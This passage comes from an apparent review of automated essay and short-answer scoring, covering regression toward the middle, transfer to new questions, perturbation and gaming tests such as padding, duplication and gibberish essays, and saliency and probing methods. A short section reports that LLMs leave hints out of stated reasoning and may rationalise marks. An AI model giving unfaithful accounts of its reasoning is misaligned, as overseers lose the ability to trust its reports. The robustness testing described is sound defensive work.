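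Some features don't have a straight-line relationship with human marks, even in the middle of their range. Foltz and colleagues measured how similar each sentence was in meaning to the next. Human marks first rose with similarity, since some connection between sentences is better than none, then fell as the essays became repetitive. The best-fitting straight line through these points slopes down, so a system that used it would, on this feature alone, give the most credit to an essay whose sentences had nothing to do with one another.

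An essay can also be unusual in its combination of features, even when each feature is common. Many students use rare words and many misspell a lot, but few do both, as a student with dyslexia who reads widely might. The training set may contain almost no such essays, and an engine that adds up the contributions of vocabulary and spelling separately can't account for the combination.

Fine-tuned models don't extrapolate linearly, so their behaviour outside the training range is harder to predict. For instance, it would have been hard to guess from the design of Ravindran and Choi's model that a third copy of the text would raise the scores of middling essays but not those of the best.

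### Why marks move towards the middle

Training can also push the marks of very good and very bad essays towards the average, even if their features lie within the normal range. Suppose that 50 training essays look much the same to a model, and that human markers gave 40 of them a 5 and the other ten a 6. The prediction with the smallest total squared error is the average:

(40 × 5 + 10 × 6) / 50 = 5.2

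The model gives all 50 essays about 5.2, which rounds to 5, and the ten best writers each lose a mark. If the numbers were reversed, the prediction would be 5.8, and the weaker essays would gain a mark instead. Top and bottom marks are usually rare, so students at the extremes tend to be the ones whose marks change. Foltz and colleagues recommend at least 10 to 20 training essays for every mark on the scale, but ten sixes won't help much if the model can't tell them from a larger number of fives.

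There is a general formula for the size of the effect. Suppose a model fitted by least squares has a correlation of ρ with human marks. Take all the essays whose human mark is z standard deviations from the average. Their average machine mark will be only

ρ² × z

standard deviations from it, measured on the same scale. With a correlation of 0.8, essays two standard deviations above the average get machine marks 0.64 × 2 = 1.28 above it. Designers can stretch the machine's marks until they are as spread out as the human ones, as e-rater's designers did. The figure then becomes ρ × z, or 1.6. Stretching reduces the pull but doesn't remove it, because it can't separate essays that the model has given the same mark.

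A scorer that follows hand-written rules doesn't need examples of every mark, so it should be less affected by this. Chifligarov, Laâguidi and colleagues found a pattern like this in *Automated Scoring of a German Written Elicited Imitation Test*, which studies a test where learners of German see a sentence briefly and then write it down from memory. A rule-based scorer did better than a trained neural model at the two ends of the scale and on sentences new to the system, while the neural model did better in the middle. However, it's much easier to write rules for scoring a copied sentence than for judging an essay.

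### What counts as unusual for an LLM grader

An LLM grader may never have been trained on marked answers, so an answer could count as unusual in several other senses. It may be unlike the text from which the model learned language, for instance if it is in a dialect that people seldom write down. It may be unlike the few marked examples that some developers put in the prompt, or contain something that the mark scheme doesn't mention. It may also be unlike the answers on which the developers tested the grader, in which case nobody may know how accurately the grader marks it.

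Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring*, point out that this type of grader relies on its general knowledge and the instructions in the prompt. Its marks may therefore differ from an expert's where a subject has its own standards. General knowledge should help greatly with unforeseen answers, since any recent model can identify hoverflies as insects, for example. But the model has no way to determine whether the examiner wanted the general word "insects" unless the mark scheme specifies this.

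Several studies have found that LLM graders bunch their marks together, although nothing forces a grader that only reads a mark scheme to mark towards the middle. The squared-error argument applies to models that learn from human marks, and such a grader has none to average.

### Weak and strong essays at Cardiff

The clearest recent example is a Cardiff University study, *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026). The researchers chose 50 essays by first-year bioscience students, each about 1,500 words long, to cover as wide a range of marks as possible. One academic had marked each essay from 0 to 100 on seven criteria. Two versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant, then marked the same essays on the same criteria.

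The researchers tried four ways of prompting ChatGPT. In the first, they gave it only the mark scheme and the essay. In the second, they gave it the essays one after another in a single chat. In the other two, they also gave it human marks, with or without the markers' written feedback.

ChatGPT's mean mark was fairly close to the human markers' mean of 66.1, ranging from 3.6 lower to 7.3 higher depending on the version and the prompt. Its marks for individual essays differed much more, from 24 below the human mark to 21 above it. ChatGPT gave weak essays higher marks than the human markers did, and strong essays lower ones. According to the researchers' fitted model, an essay with a human mark of 50 would get about 16 more from ChatGPT, and one with a human mark of 80 would get about 13 less.

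Added up, those figures imply a mark of about 66 for the first essay and 67 for the second, although the human markers put them 30 marks apart. On this estimate ChatGPT hardly separated the two essays, though Kay and colleagues say it could broadly recognise better and weaker ones. The estimate pools both versions and all four ways of prompting, so the best combination may have done better.

Random variation between runs can't explain the pattern. When ChatGPT marked 15 of the essays five times each, the standard deviation of an essay's overall marks was typically only one or two points.

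As with the OpRaise essays, human marking errors could explain part of it, since each essay had only one marker. If half of the variation in the human marks was random, which is a pessimistic assumption, a perfect marker would give the essays marked 50 an average of 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 66 = 58, and those marked 80 an average of 73. These shifts, 8 up and 7 down, are about half the size of those the study found, so the rest would still need another explanation.

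Kay and colleagues suspect the wording of the mark scheme. Neighbouring levels often differ by a single word, such as "good", "excellent" or "outstanding". An experienced marker has learned what a department means by "outstanding", but ChatGPT can infer very little from the word alone. This is plausible, but if it were the full explanation, examples of human marks and feedback should have helped a great deal, and the improvement was modest and inconsistent. The researchers didn't test a mark scheme with more concrete descriptions, which would have checked this directly.

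Alternatively, ChatGPT may tend to give the marks that essays usually get. Most marks in this course fell between 52 and 75, so a mark in the sixties is a safe guess when the model is uncertain about an essay. Nobody has shown that this happens.

The second way of prompting gave the narrowest spread of marks, though the researchers couldn't identify why. This matters because a busy lecturer might paste one essay after another into the same chat.

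Both versions of ChatGPT are now well behind the best models, and 50 essays from one course is a small sample. But newer models also often misjudged the best and worst essays in the OpRaise team's research, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026).

### Short answers where the middle is hardest

The biology answers that Gurin Schleifer and colleagues studied show the opposite pattern. High-school students in Israel explained why smoking, or a shortage of red blood cells, makes exercise difficult. The mark scheme lists ten points that a full explanation should contain, and the marker decides whether each is present. The researchers compared an expert's decisions on 304 answers with those of a second expert, a fine-tuned BERT-type model, and three LLM graders: GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

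All the automated systems did very well on answers that contained all ten points or none. They did worse on partly right answers, especially the LLM graders. With two examples in each prompt, GPT-4o disagreed with the expert on an average of three or more of the ten points when an answer contained between four and six of them. More examples helped. The fine-tuned model, which had learned from 669 students' answers, was better overall than the LLM graders, though the GPT models beat it on fully correct answers. The second expert was about equally accurate across the range.

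This is not what a steady rate of mistakes would produce. Suppose a grader credits a missing point with probability a and overlooks a point that is present with probability b. For an answer with k of the ten points, the expected number of disagreements is

(10 − k) × a + k × b

This is a straight line in k, so the figure for a half-right answer would be midway between the figures for an empty answer and a perfect one. The graders did worse than that on partly right answers, most likely because students tend to express the points in them vaguely or connect them wrongly, which makes each point harder to judge.

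An answer with an extreme mark is therefore not always unusual. If a question awards marks for ten points, an answer can include all ten in only one way but exactly five in 252 ways, before counting differences in wording. A perfect answer to such a question closely resembles the mark scheme. In an essay exam, the best work may be unlike anything the examiners have seen, and the mark scheme describes it with a word like "outstanding".

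So a developer can't assume that the same students are at risk on every test. On the biology questions, the students at risk are those who half understand the topic, and they would also benefit most from an accurate diagnosis.

### Questions the system has never seen

A content scorer trained on answers to one question mostly learns what earns marks on that question. It may learn that "scratch" goes with high marks on the question about topaz, which doesn't help it score answers to a question about anaemia. Collecting and marking hundreds of answers to every new question is expensive, so developers would like a scorer that can apply a mark scheme it wasn't trained on.

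Sun, Gombert and colleagues (2026), in *ALICE*, tested this with 16,572 answers by German school students to 112 questions in science and mathematics. They kept all answers to 22 randomly chosen questions out of training. One question in the collection asks for two statements of the form "the more … the more" about how to position a solar cell. The mark scheme requires one statement about the angle of the light and one about the illuminated area. A student wrote that the voltage was higher the more directly the light shone on the panel, and lower the more of the panel was covered. A scorer not trained on the question has to work out that "covered" refers to the area.

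The best systems in the study rate how well an answer matches the description of each level in the mark scheme, then choose the level with the highest rating. They learn to match answers with descriptions, which they can also do for a new question. Scorers that only learned to assign labels such as "correct" from the answer and a sample solution generally performed less well, especially when judging particular concepts and skills.

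The table gives the results in macro-F1, on a scale from 0 to 100. The F1 for each level is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the proportion of answers the system put at that level that belong there, and R is the proportion of answers belonging there that the system put at that level. Macro-F1 is the average over all the levels, so a rare level counts as much as a common one.

| What the system judged | Best trained system, known questions | Best trained system, new questions | GPT-5-mini without training, new questions |
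|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer was correct | 76.7 | 69.5 | 66.1 |
| Use of scientific concepts | 72.5 | 60.0 | 59.9 |
| Scientific skills, such as reasoning | 71.8 | 65.4 | 59.5 |

On correctness, the best trained system lost about seven points on new questions, and its QWK fell from 0.78 to 0.70. The loss was larger for the use of concepts. Some of the drop might be due to the new questions themselves, because there were only 22, and only two were in physics. Testing GPT-5-mini on the known questions as well would have helped settle this. It had not been trained on any of the answers, so a lower score on the new questions would have suggested that they were harder.

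GPT-5-mini came close to the trained systems on correctness and concepts, but only because its prompt included the mark scheme. Its score for correctness was 43.3 when the prompt gave just the names of the levels, 64.0 with a description of each level, and 66.1 with the question and a sample solution as well. GPT-5-mini is a small model from 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 would probably do better.

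A 2026 competition was based on an earlier version of the same collection. Its organisers, Gombert, Sun and colleagues (2026), write in *Report on the BEA 2026 Shared Task on Rubric-based Short Answer Scoring* that new questions remain "a central challenge". *RETUYT-INCO at BEA 2026 Shared Task 2* (Sastre, Remersaro and colleagues, 2026) reports that, when systems had to choose between two labels, one team came fourth both on new answers to known questions, with a QWK of 0.674, and on new questions, with a QWK of 0.49.

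The winning team, from the German research institute IWM, took first place on both known and new questions. It fine-tuned open models from Alibaba's Qwen family and rewrote the mark schemes as decision trees, among other measures. In IWM's *AI grades student answers* (2026), the team's leader, Detmar Meurers, says that reliable marking is only possible with specialised methods of this kind and that general AI applications are not enough. The competition's ranking supports the first claim, but the second looks too strong, given that GPT-5-mini, without training for the task, came within four points of the best trained system at judging the correctness of answers to new questions.

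Essay scorers seem to transfer to new questions more easily. Gayed trained the Gemma model on essays about only two questions and then had it mark essays on eight others. It lost little accuracy, with a QWK of 0.702 against the human low, medium and high bands. This makes sense because well-organised essays on different topics have much in common, whereas good answers about topaz and anaemia share no facts. All the essays were of the same type, so the result may not hold for stories or summaries.

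Such good transfer could also mean that the scores depend little on what an essay is about. A scorer like that would work equally well on every topic, but it would also give a high mark to a fluent essay that answers the wrong question.

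## How a scoring system is tested for these failures

Most of the experiments described so far are perturbation tests. A researcher alters answers in a known way, has the system mark both versions, and compares the change in the mark with the change that should have occurred. The two versions ideally differ in only one respect, so if the mark changes by the wrong amount, the researcher has a good idea why. Comparing answers from two different students is less informative because the answers differ in many ways.

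*Beyond Accuracy* (2020), a general guide to testing language software, describes two forms of this idea. In an invariance test, which suits a search for oversensitivity, the change shouldn't matter and the output should stay the same. In a directional expectation test, which suits a search for overstability, the output should move in a particular direction. In both, the tester compares only the machine's marks for the original and changed answers. A developer can run such tests on thousands of answers without having people mark them first, but deciding what difference to expect is hard.

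### Designing the test

A tester first has to state what should and shouldn't affect the mark on the exam, because the same change to a response should affect marks on some exams but not others. Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024), in *Beyond Agreement*, compared the mark schemes of four English-language tests and one collection of learners' essays. All five reward a wide vocabulary and varied sentences, so they expected marks to rise when they rewrote essays in more complex language. Walsh and Ivan's test of personal and professional skills doesn't measure writing, so the same rewriting should not change its marks.

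Researchers disagree about whether synonym swaps should lower the mark. Deng and colleagues treated a lower mark after a swap as a failure of their grader. Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, expected swaps to lower the mark, because careless synonyms spoil the wording. In one of their examples, a happy man who lived a simple life becomes a grinning man who lived a bare one. Both teams used software to make similar changes, so a grader that did well on one test would tend to do badly on the other.

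The next step is to choose answers that cover many questions and every score level. The result for one question may be far from typical, as Ding and colleagues' results for random-letter answers show. In Ravindran and Choi's study, the best essays gained little from duplication, so a sample of only excellent essays would have made duplication look harmless.

The number of answers matters too. If the changes in mark have a standard deviation of s, the average change over n answers has a margin of error of about

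1.96 × s / √n

If s is one mark, the margin is 0.44 marks either way with 20 answers and 0.09 with 500. A tester who wants results for each score level or student group needs enough answers in each one.

The alteration should change only one feature of an essay, which is difficult to achieve with a rewrite. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo correct the errors in essays, then make the corrected text more complex or simpler. They checked the results with seven measures, including length, sentence structure and the density of errors. Correcting errors left vocabulary and sentence structure almost unchanged, as intended. To check whether the meaning had changed, they converted each version into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what a text is about, and calculated the similarity between embeddings, with 1 as the maximum. The corrected essays scored about 0.94 and the more complex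 ones about 0.75.

The similarity figure of 0.75 is hard to interpret because it combines differences in style and meaning, which only a reader can separate. For example, one student wrote about saving up to open a store that sells branded shoes. In the complex version of the essay, the student hopes to "inaugurate my own boutique". This is mostly a change of style, but a boutique isn't quite the same as a store.

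Before seeing any results, the tester should write down the expected change, including its size if possible. Otherwise it's easy to justify whatever the scorer did. Predicting only the direction of the change sets a weak standard. Shuffling the paragraphs of an essay lowered the marks from Ravindran and Choi's model by 0.06 on average, which is in the right direction but probably much too small.

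People can supply the size by re-marking a sample of the altered answers. They should see these mixed in with unaltered ones, without knowing which are which, because a marker who knows that someone has tampered with an essay will look for damage. If h is the human mark and m the machine's, the tester can then compare two changes:

m(x′) − m(x) and h(x′) − h(x)

The difference between them is a much better measure of the machine's error than the machine's change alone.

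The machine should mark both versions under identical conditions. An LLM grader should also mark the unaltered answers twice, to show how much marks change by chance. On the Brazilian essays that Sunkavalli studied, marks varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 43 points. The difference between two runs on the same unaltered essay would therefore have a standard deviation of 43 × √2, or about 61 points.

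The result also applies only to the model and prompt tested. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, had LLMs mark a computer-vision exam taken by 570 students. The best combination of model and prompt was off by an average of 1.64 marks out of 35, while two human graders differed by 2.61. But when the researchers added a short instruction to be a strict grader, 14 of 17 open models were off by 8 marks or more, or stopped grading. A developer who rewords the prompt after a robustness test should run the test again.

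Finally, the tester should report the average change in marks and how many marks rose, fell and stayed the same, all broken down by score level and by group of students.

### The first systematic toolkit

ETS researchers had already patented a similar procedure, described in *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines* (Higgins, Bejar and colleagues, 2019). The procedure transforms students' responses, scores them again, and uses the change in scores to estimate how easily test-takers could game the engine. Kabra and colleagues assembled a broader set of tests and released it publicly.

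Their toolkit can add text to an essay, such as song lyrics, extracts from speeches, Wikipedia sentences or repeated lines from the essay itself. It can delete sentences from the beginning or end, or at random. It can also introduce grammar errors, replace words with synonyms, shuffle sentences, or replace the whole essay with one from the BABEL generator. The tester chooses where to make the change and how much of the essay to change, up to about 25%.

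The test used 2,600 responses from the ASAP essay sets and five scorers from the preceding years, all of which agreed fairly well with human markers on ordinary essays. Nearly all the altered essays should have lost marks, but EASE, an open-source feature-based engine, raised the marks of about 82% of them. LSTM-MoT, a neural network, raised the marks of only about 7%. It did well on three of the four kinds of test but failed the fourth, giving BABEL essays an average of 33.9 out of 60 on one essay set.

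The toolkit can also add text while keeping the essay's total length fixed. When the researchers let the essay grow instead, more marks went up, provided the new text was at the start or the end. This comparison begins to separate the effect of the added words from the effect of length.

Kabra and colleagues also asked 200 people to mark altered responses. The table shows some of the results.

| Change to the response | People who lowered the mark | People who raised it | Average drop |
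|---|---|---|---|
| Song lyrics added | 91.8% | 3.2% | 32.8% |
| Grammar errors introduced | 91.3% | 6.2% | 39.5% |
| True but irrelevant facts added | 88.6% | 8.6% | 29.2% |
| False statements added | 79.9% | 10.6% | 23.9% |
| Sentences repeated | 71.6% | 13.6% | 15.6% |
| Sentences shuffled | 68.6% | 14.5% | 24.2% |

Most people lowered the mark for every change, as the researchers expected, but about one person in seven gave a shuffled response a higher mark than the original. The researchers had also expected false statements to lower the mark more than true ones, but participants took off slightly less for false statements. This difference may be due to chance, but it is a reason not to rely only on intuition about how the mark should change. The survey also has a weakness, since some participants saw the original response and its score first, and they weren't necessarily experienced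 markers.

Wang and colleagues criticised the toolkit because its alterations didn't focus on the features that matter most in essay scoring and didn't hold other features constant. Adding song lyrics, for example, changes an essay's topic, style and flow at once, so if the mark falls, nobody can tell which change caused it.

Their own experiment shows that a more controlled test can reveal weaknesses that a figure for agreement misses. On TOEFL essays, a fine-tuned DeBERTa model had a QWK of 0.74 with human markers, while GPT-4, with no marked examples, reached only 0.38. On a scale from 1 to 5, misspelling some words lowered DeBERTa's marks by 0.92 and GPT-4's by 0.80. Shuffling all the sentences lowered DeBERTa's marks by 0.06 and GPT-4's by 0.29. So the model that agreed much better with human markers hardly responded to sentence order, although the mark scheme includes organisation.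 GPT-4's drop may also be too small, since the mark scheme gives only the direction of the expected change, not its size. Both models are now several generations old, so these figures don't describe current graders.

### A complete case

Walsh and Ivan (2026) tested an LLM-based scoring system in several ways. The exam is a situational judgment test, which describes a difficult situation, such as a disagreement in a group project, and asks applicants what the people involved should do. The system, which combines GPT-5 series models with a regression, marked 545 responses to 30 items. The average mark was 3.11, with a standard deviation of 1.17.

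In the first experiment, Walsh and Ivan made the answers longer without adding anything useful. Restating the scenario, or adding a sentence that named the skill being tested, made little difference to the marks. Adding a memorised stock phrase raised marks slightly, by an average of about 0.2, which is an effect size of 0.16 (the average change divided by the standard deviation of the marks). Duplicating large passages lowered marks by an average of about 0.3, an effect size of −0.24.

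Walsh and Ivan present the result for duplication as encouraging, since copying text raised marks in studies of older systems. In this system it lowers them, so students have no reason to try it. But this exam doesn't measure writing, and a duplicated answer contains the same ideas as the original, so a strict invariance test would require the mark to stay the same. By that standard the system is slightly oversensitive, and a student who accidentally pastes a paragraph twice loses marks for something irrelevant. This error is a much smaller problem than inflated marks.

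In the second experiment, on writing quality, Walsh and Ivan introduced random errors into the text and found no meaningful effect until they had altered about 35% of the characters. At that rate, if the errors fall independently, only 0.65⁶ of six-letter words, or about one in 13, contain no errors. Few genuine answers contain that many errors. Human markers may be less tolerant, since Walsh and Ivan cite an earlier study in which trained raters gave clearly different marks to texts with and without spelling errors.

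They also rewrote the answers at different reading levels, measured by the Flesch-Kincaid formula:

grade level = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

The reading level roughly corresponds to a year of American schooling. One answer suggested "outlining a rough timeline" and holding a short meeting to adjust it. In the simplified version, the group makes "a simple plan with dates". The reading level fell from 11.7 to 2.5, and both versions got a mark of 4.6.

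| Average reading level | Average number of words | Average mark |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 42.3 | 2.89 |
| 4.7 | 47.1 | 3.00 |
| 6.5 | 48.9 | 3.05 |
| 7.6 | 48.2 | 3.10 |
| 8.6 | 47.7 | 3.08 |
| 10.5 (original) | 54.0 | 3.11 |
| 13.2 | 48.9 | 3.22 |

Walsh and Ivan conclude that reading level hardly matters, and the differences are very small between versions up to about six grades apart. Marks still rise slightly with reading level, and the average is 0.33 higher for the most complex version than for the simplest, a bigger change than duplication caused. The simplest answers were also 22% shorter than the originals, so some may have lost content and deserved a lower mark. Shortening can't explain why the most complex version, which was also shorter than the original, got the highest marks of all.

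In the third experiment, Walsh and Ivan paired answers with the wrong questions. The average mark fell from 3.11 to 1.69 when the new question tested a different skill, but only to 2.38 when it tested the same skill. A scorer that rewarded any fluent, thoughtful answer would have given similar marks in both cases, so the gap suggests that this scorer's marks depend on evidence of the particular skill.

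However, 65% of the answers paired with a different skill got more than the lowest possible mark of 1.0. An answer to a different question about the same skill is harder to judge. It may give good general advice about collaboration, but it doesn't deal with the situation in the question. Whether it deserves 2.38 depends on the mark scheme, and people would have to re-mark some of these answers to find out.

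Walsh and Ivan both work for Acuity Insights, the company that runs the exam. They disclose this and urge other developers to publish similar tests. The same company chose the tricks, set the standard for success and has an interest in the outcome, though that doesn't make the figures wrong. An independent team might well have tried other tricks, such as a wider range of stock phrases. Walsh and Ivan tried only one and say such phrases need more study. They also caution that the results may not hold for systems that use less capable models or use LLMs differently.

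### What an average change can hide

Walsh and Ivan report their results as Cohen's d, which puts changes on a common scale so that readers can compare exams with different ranges of marks. For altered answers there are two versions of it, as *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* explains:

d = average change / standard deviation of the marks

d_z = average change / standard deviation of the changes

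The first compares the change with the differences between students. The second compares it with the variation from one answer to the next, which is why *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science* calls it a signal-to-noise measure. If the marks are equally spread out before and after the alteration, and the two sets correlate at r, then

d_z = d / √(2(1 − r))

Suppose an alteration lowers marks by 0.2 on average, and the marks have a standard deviation of 1.2. Then d is 0.17, which is less than a small effect by the usual convention. If the marks with and without the alteration correlate at 0.98, d_z for the same 0.2-mark drop is 0.17 / 0.2, or about 0.83, which is large by the same convention.

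Walsh and Ivan's figures are of the first kind, as the reading-level results confirm. The simplest version lost 0.22 marks, and dividing this by the standard deviation of the marks gives the 0.19 that Walsh and Ivan report.

Jadhav and colleagues used the second kind, d_z. Llama took an average of 1.90 marks out of ten off essays rewritten in informal language, and they report a d of 4.25, which they describe as rarely seen in behavioural research. The d is so large because the penalty was nearly the same for every essay. Marks were whole numbers, so these figures are possible for 20 essays only if at least 16 lost exactly two marks. Ranking effects by d_z can therefore be misleading. For non-native phrasing, Llama took off 1.35 marks with a d of 2.30, while Qwen took off only 0.90 marks but had a larger d of 2.92. A report should always give the change in marks alongside any effect size.

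Neither version of d can detect changes that cancel out. Suppose 200 answers are rewritten in plainer English with their content unchanged, and two scorers mark them again. Scorer A gives every answer the same mark as before. Scorer B raises 100 answers by one mark and lowers the other 100 by one.

| | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| Average change | 0 | 0 |
| Cohen's d, using the standard deviation of the marks | 0 | 0 |
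| Answers that gained a mark | 0 | 100 |
| Answers that lost a mark | 0 | 100 |
| Average size of change, ignoring direction | 0 | 1 |

Scorer A is perfectly robust to this change, and Scorer B gets all 200 answers wrong. A report that gave only the average or the effect size would make them look identical. Testing more answers wouldn't help, because Scorer B's average would stay at zero.

A breakdown by score level or group might reveal the problem. If Scorer B raised the weak answers and lowered the strong ones, the average changes for those levels would be +1 and −1. But if the gains and losses were unrelated to score level or the student's background, every subgroup would also average about zero, and only the counts or the average size of the change would reveal the problem.

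In Kabra and colleagues' experiments, a scorer called Memory-Nets raised the scores of 49.2% of altered essays by an average of 23.5% and lowered the rest by about the same amount, so the overall average change was less than 0.5%. The researchers had counted rises and falls separately, and concluded that the model was responding to the alterations but in no particular direction.

### What altered answers leave out

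Random typing errors are easy to generate, but they aren't much like the mistakes students make. A student who writes "vineager" is spelling by ear, and software that changes letters at random would seldom produce that word. Random errors harmed Horbach and colleagues' scorers more than real ones did, but they could understate the harm from other kinds of mistakes. They rarely turn one word into another plausible one, so they don't test whether a scorer can handle an ambiguous misspelling such as "glycogon". The grammar errors in Kabra and colleagues' toolkit are also unrealistic, since few students would write that Anita "to the park is going for a walk". Real mistakes collected from earlier exams would make a better test.

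Tests also cover only the tricks that somebody has thought of. Exact duplication is now a standard test, and a developer could easily make a system reject it, but that system could still reward the reworded repetition that misled e-rater in 2001. Inviting outsiders to attack a system, as Powers and colleagues did, is slow and hard to repeat in the same way on every system, but it can reveal tricks the developer hasn't thought of.

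Honest but unusual answers are even harder to cover, because altering ordinary answers doesn't produce them. Shuffling, padding or misspelling a typical letter about computers won't turn it into one written from the family dog's point of view. A developer has to search for rare answers among real scripts or ask good writers to produce some.

### Looking inside the scorer

Some researchers study what happens inside a model to try to learn what its marks depend on without having to guess which alterations to test. Saliency methods, such as the integrated gradients method that Singla and colleagues used, give each word a number for its contribution to the mark.

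In one essay about censorship in libraries, the SkipFlow model gave no weight to any word after the first 30% of the text. The memory network gave more weight to words such as "to", "of" and "are" than to "shelves" and "libraries". The BERT model gave most of the weight to special markers that separate pieces of text and aren't part of the essay.

The meaning of these numbers is less clear. The marker at the start of the text summarizes the essay, so a large weight on it doesn't necessarily mean the model ignored the words. Wang and colleagues argue that integrated gradients doesn't account for how words interact, so it can't pick up qualities such as cohesion or sentence structure. When they swapped the order of words in TOEFL essays, the marks from their BERT-type models fell by more than one point out of five. That drop would be surprising if such models treated an essay as a bag of words,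 as Singla and colleagues concluded theirs did, though the two teams trained their models differently.

Saliency methods also vary in quality. *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing* (2024) had people judge the explanations. Integrated gradients did best, and some other methods weren't significantly better than choosing words at random. Williamson cites assessment researchers who judged in 2024 that saliency values couldn't yet explain machine marks satisfactorily. Many explanation methods build a second, simpler model to explain the original, and this simpler model can misrepresent what the original does.

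One way to check an explanation of a mark is to delete the text it ranks as important. If the ranking is right, the mark should change more than when the same amount of other text is deleted. *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026) uses deletion tests to compare two kinds of explanation for marks given to teachers' lessons. SHAP estimates each part's contribution to a model's output, while the alternative is an LLM's own ranking of the sentences that mattered. A deletion test is a kind of perturbation test, so researchers who look inside the model still need altered answers.

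However, saliency can make those alterations more effective. When Singla and colleagues deleted 40% of the words, starting with the least salient, the memory network's marks hardly changed. A similar deletion in an earlier experiment that didn't use saliency had lowered marks by 20%, so that experiment overstated the model's sensitivity to missing text.

### Asking the grader for its reasons

An LLM grader can be told to explain its mark, and the explanations are often good. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave reasons close in meaning to those of human raters. This similarity makes the reasons useful as feedback, but it is weak evidence about how the model arrived at the mark, because a model trained on many teachers' comments can write a plausible one for almost any mark.

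*Faithful or Fabricated* (2026) summarises research in which LLMs used a hint to reach an answer but left it out of their stated reasoning. Newer reasoning models often did the same. A stated reason can also be false, like the one Deng and colleagues' grader gave for rejecting the garbled topaz answer. Williamson quotes other researchers' warning that GPT-4's reasons may be rationalisations of marks that depend on irrelevant features.

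Stated reasons can still serve as evidence, because a tester can check whether they change when the essay does. Wang and colleagues gave three trained annotators GPT-4 Turbo's feedback on original and altered essays, but not the essays themselves. The annotators could identify the change in all of the cases where the language had been made more complex, 80% of those with swapped words, and only 20% of those where the sentences of the whole essay had been shuffled. The feedback often criticised the organisation of the original essays too, so there was less difference to notice.

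### An experiment on 25 models

A more direct approach is to intervene in the model's internal calculations. This usually starts with a probe, which *Activations as Features* (2025) describes as a simple linear model trained to predict some property of a text from the numbers a network computes while processing it. If a probe can predict the human mark, those numbers contain information about quality. But *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) points out that probing doesn't show that this information causes the model's output.

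Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) tested both things in *Inside the Scorer*, using 25 small open models that marked 75 answers from BESTEP, a test of academic English for college students in Taiwan. These were base models, which have learned to continue text but haven't been trained further to follow instructions. Probes on each model's best layer explained an average of 77% of the variation in human marks for full essays, 63% for emails and 43% for short answers.

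The researchers tested whether the models separately assessed the six criteria in the mark schemes, such as grammar, vocabulary and cohesion. They had another LLM rewrite 26 good answers, making each new version worse on only one criterion. Two trained raters confirmed which criterion had been made worse in all 104 new versions. For each criterion, the researchers then averaged the differences between a model's internal numbers for the good and worsened versions. This average gave a "direction", for example from bad grammar to good grammar.

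They then added a direction to the model's calculations while it was marking a spoiled answer. To measure small effects, they used the probability p(k) that the model assigned to each possible mark k, and calculated the expected mark:

expected mark = Σ k × p(k)

The grammar and vocabulary directions helped an answer with spoiled grammar almost equally. If the model judged grammar separately, the grammar direction should have helped more. For five of the six criteria, adding the matching direction raised the mark by an average of between 0.17 and 0.36. But across all the comparisons, the matching direction raised the mark by only 0.007 more than a mismatched one, or about 2% of the effect.

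The direction for spelling and punctuation had the strongest general effect on marks. The direction for argument relevance was among the most distinct from the others, but adding it had no detectable effect. Huang and colleagues say this suggests, but does not prove, that the marks depend more on surface features than on the information about quality that a probe can find in the same model.

This would be worrying in a real grader, because a model could report separate marks for grammar, vocabulary and cohesion that all came from one general impression. Human markers do this too, and researchers call it the halo effect. The data contained no separate human marks for each criterion, so it could not show whether the models were worse than human markers.

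The result also may not apply directly to the graders that exam boards would use. The largest model had about 10 billion parameters, and the typical model's marks correlated with human marks at only 0.41. The seven models that agreed best with humans showed the same pattern, but even they were far from the standard of a working system. The spoiled answers may also have contained faults other than the intended one. The raters confirmed that the intended fault was recognisable, but not that it was the only change, and a misspelled verb can easily look like a grammar error. This may be why the directions for grammar and spelling were indistinguishable in the short answers.

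Such experiments also require access to a model's internal numbers, which outsiders don't have for closed models such as OpenAI's GPT series. An exam board that uses a closed model can read the model's stated reasons, but to find out what the marks depend on, the board has to alter answers and see how the marks change.

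## Training changes, warning flags and human review

When a test reveals a weakness in a scorer, the developer can try to repair the scorer, or leave it alone, detect the answers it is likely to misjudge and have people mark those. ETS has done both with e-rater, adding features for coherence and grammaticality and a detector for BABEL essays.

### Reducing the influence of length

The simplest fix is to delete a fragile feature. Foltz, Rosenstein and colleagues (2012), in *Improving Reliability Throughout the Automated Scoring Development Process*, argue that a word count isn't a valid measure of writing, however closely it correlates with human marks. But Ding and colleagues' older short-answer scorer agreed less well with human markers once they removed its letter-sequence features. Deleting a feature also does little good if other features carry the same information. Without a word count,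 an engine like e-rater could still respond to length through the average length of an essay's parts.

A neural network has no list of features from which length could simply be deleted. In *Countering the Influence of Essay Length in Neural Essay Scoring*, Jeon and Strube (2021) began by showing how much length can help such a network. Many neural scorers of the time converted each word into a list of numbers and averaged the lists over the essay, which removes most of the effect of length. To restore this effect, Jeon and Strube divided each essay's total by the average length of essays on the same question, so an essay of half the average length ended up with numbers roughly half the usual size.

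On the ASAP essays, this crude change raised QWK from 0.736 to 0.766, about level with the best neural systems in the comparison. On TOEFL essays, whose marks correlate less with length (0.59, against 0.70 for ASAP), accuracy hardly changed. Some of the neural systems' apparent progress on ASAP may therefore have come from essay length.

As a countermeasure, Jeon and Strube gave the model three numbers that depend on an essay's content. They sorted the marked essays on each question into low, middle and high groups, and measured how much a new essay's vocabulary differed from each group's:

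difference = Σ p(w) × log[ p(w) / q(w) ]

Here p(w) is the word w's share of all the words in the group, q(w) is its share of the words in the new essay, and the sum runs over all the words. The difference is 0 if every word has the same share in both. Pasting an essay in twice doesn't change any word's share, so it doesn't change these numbers.

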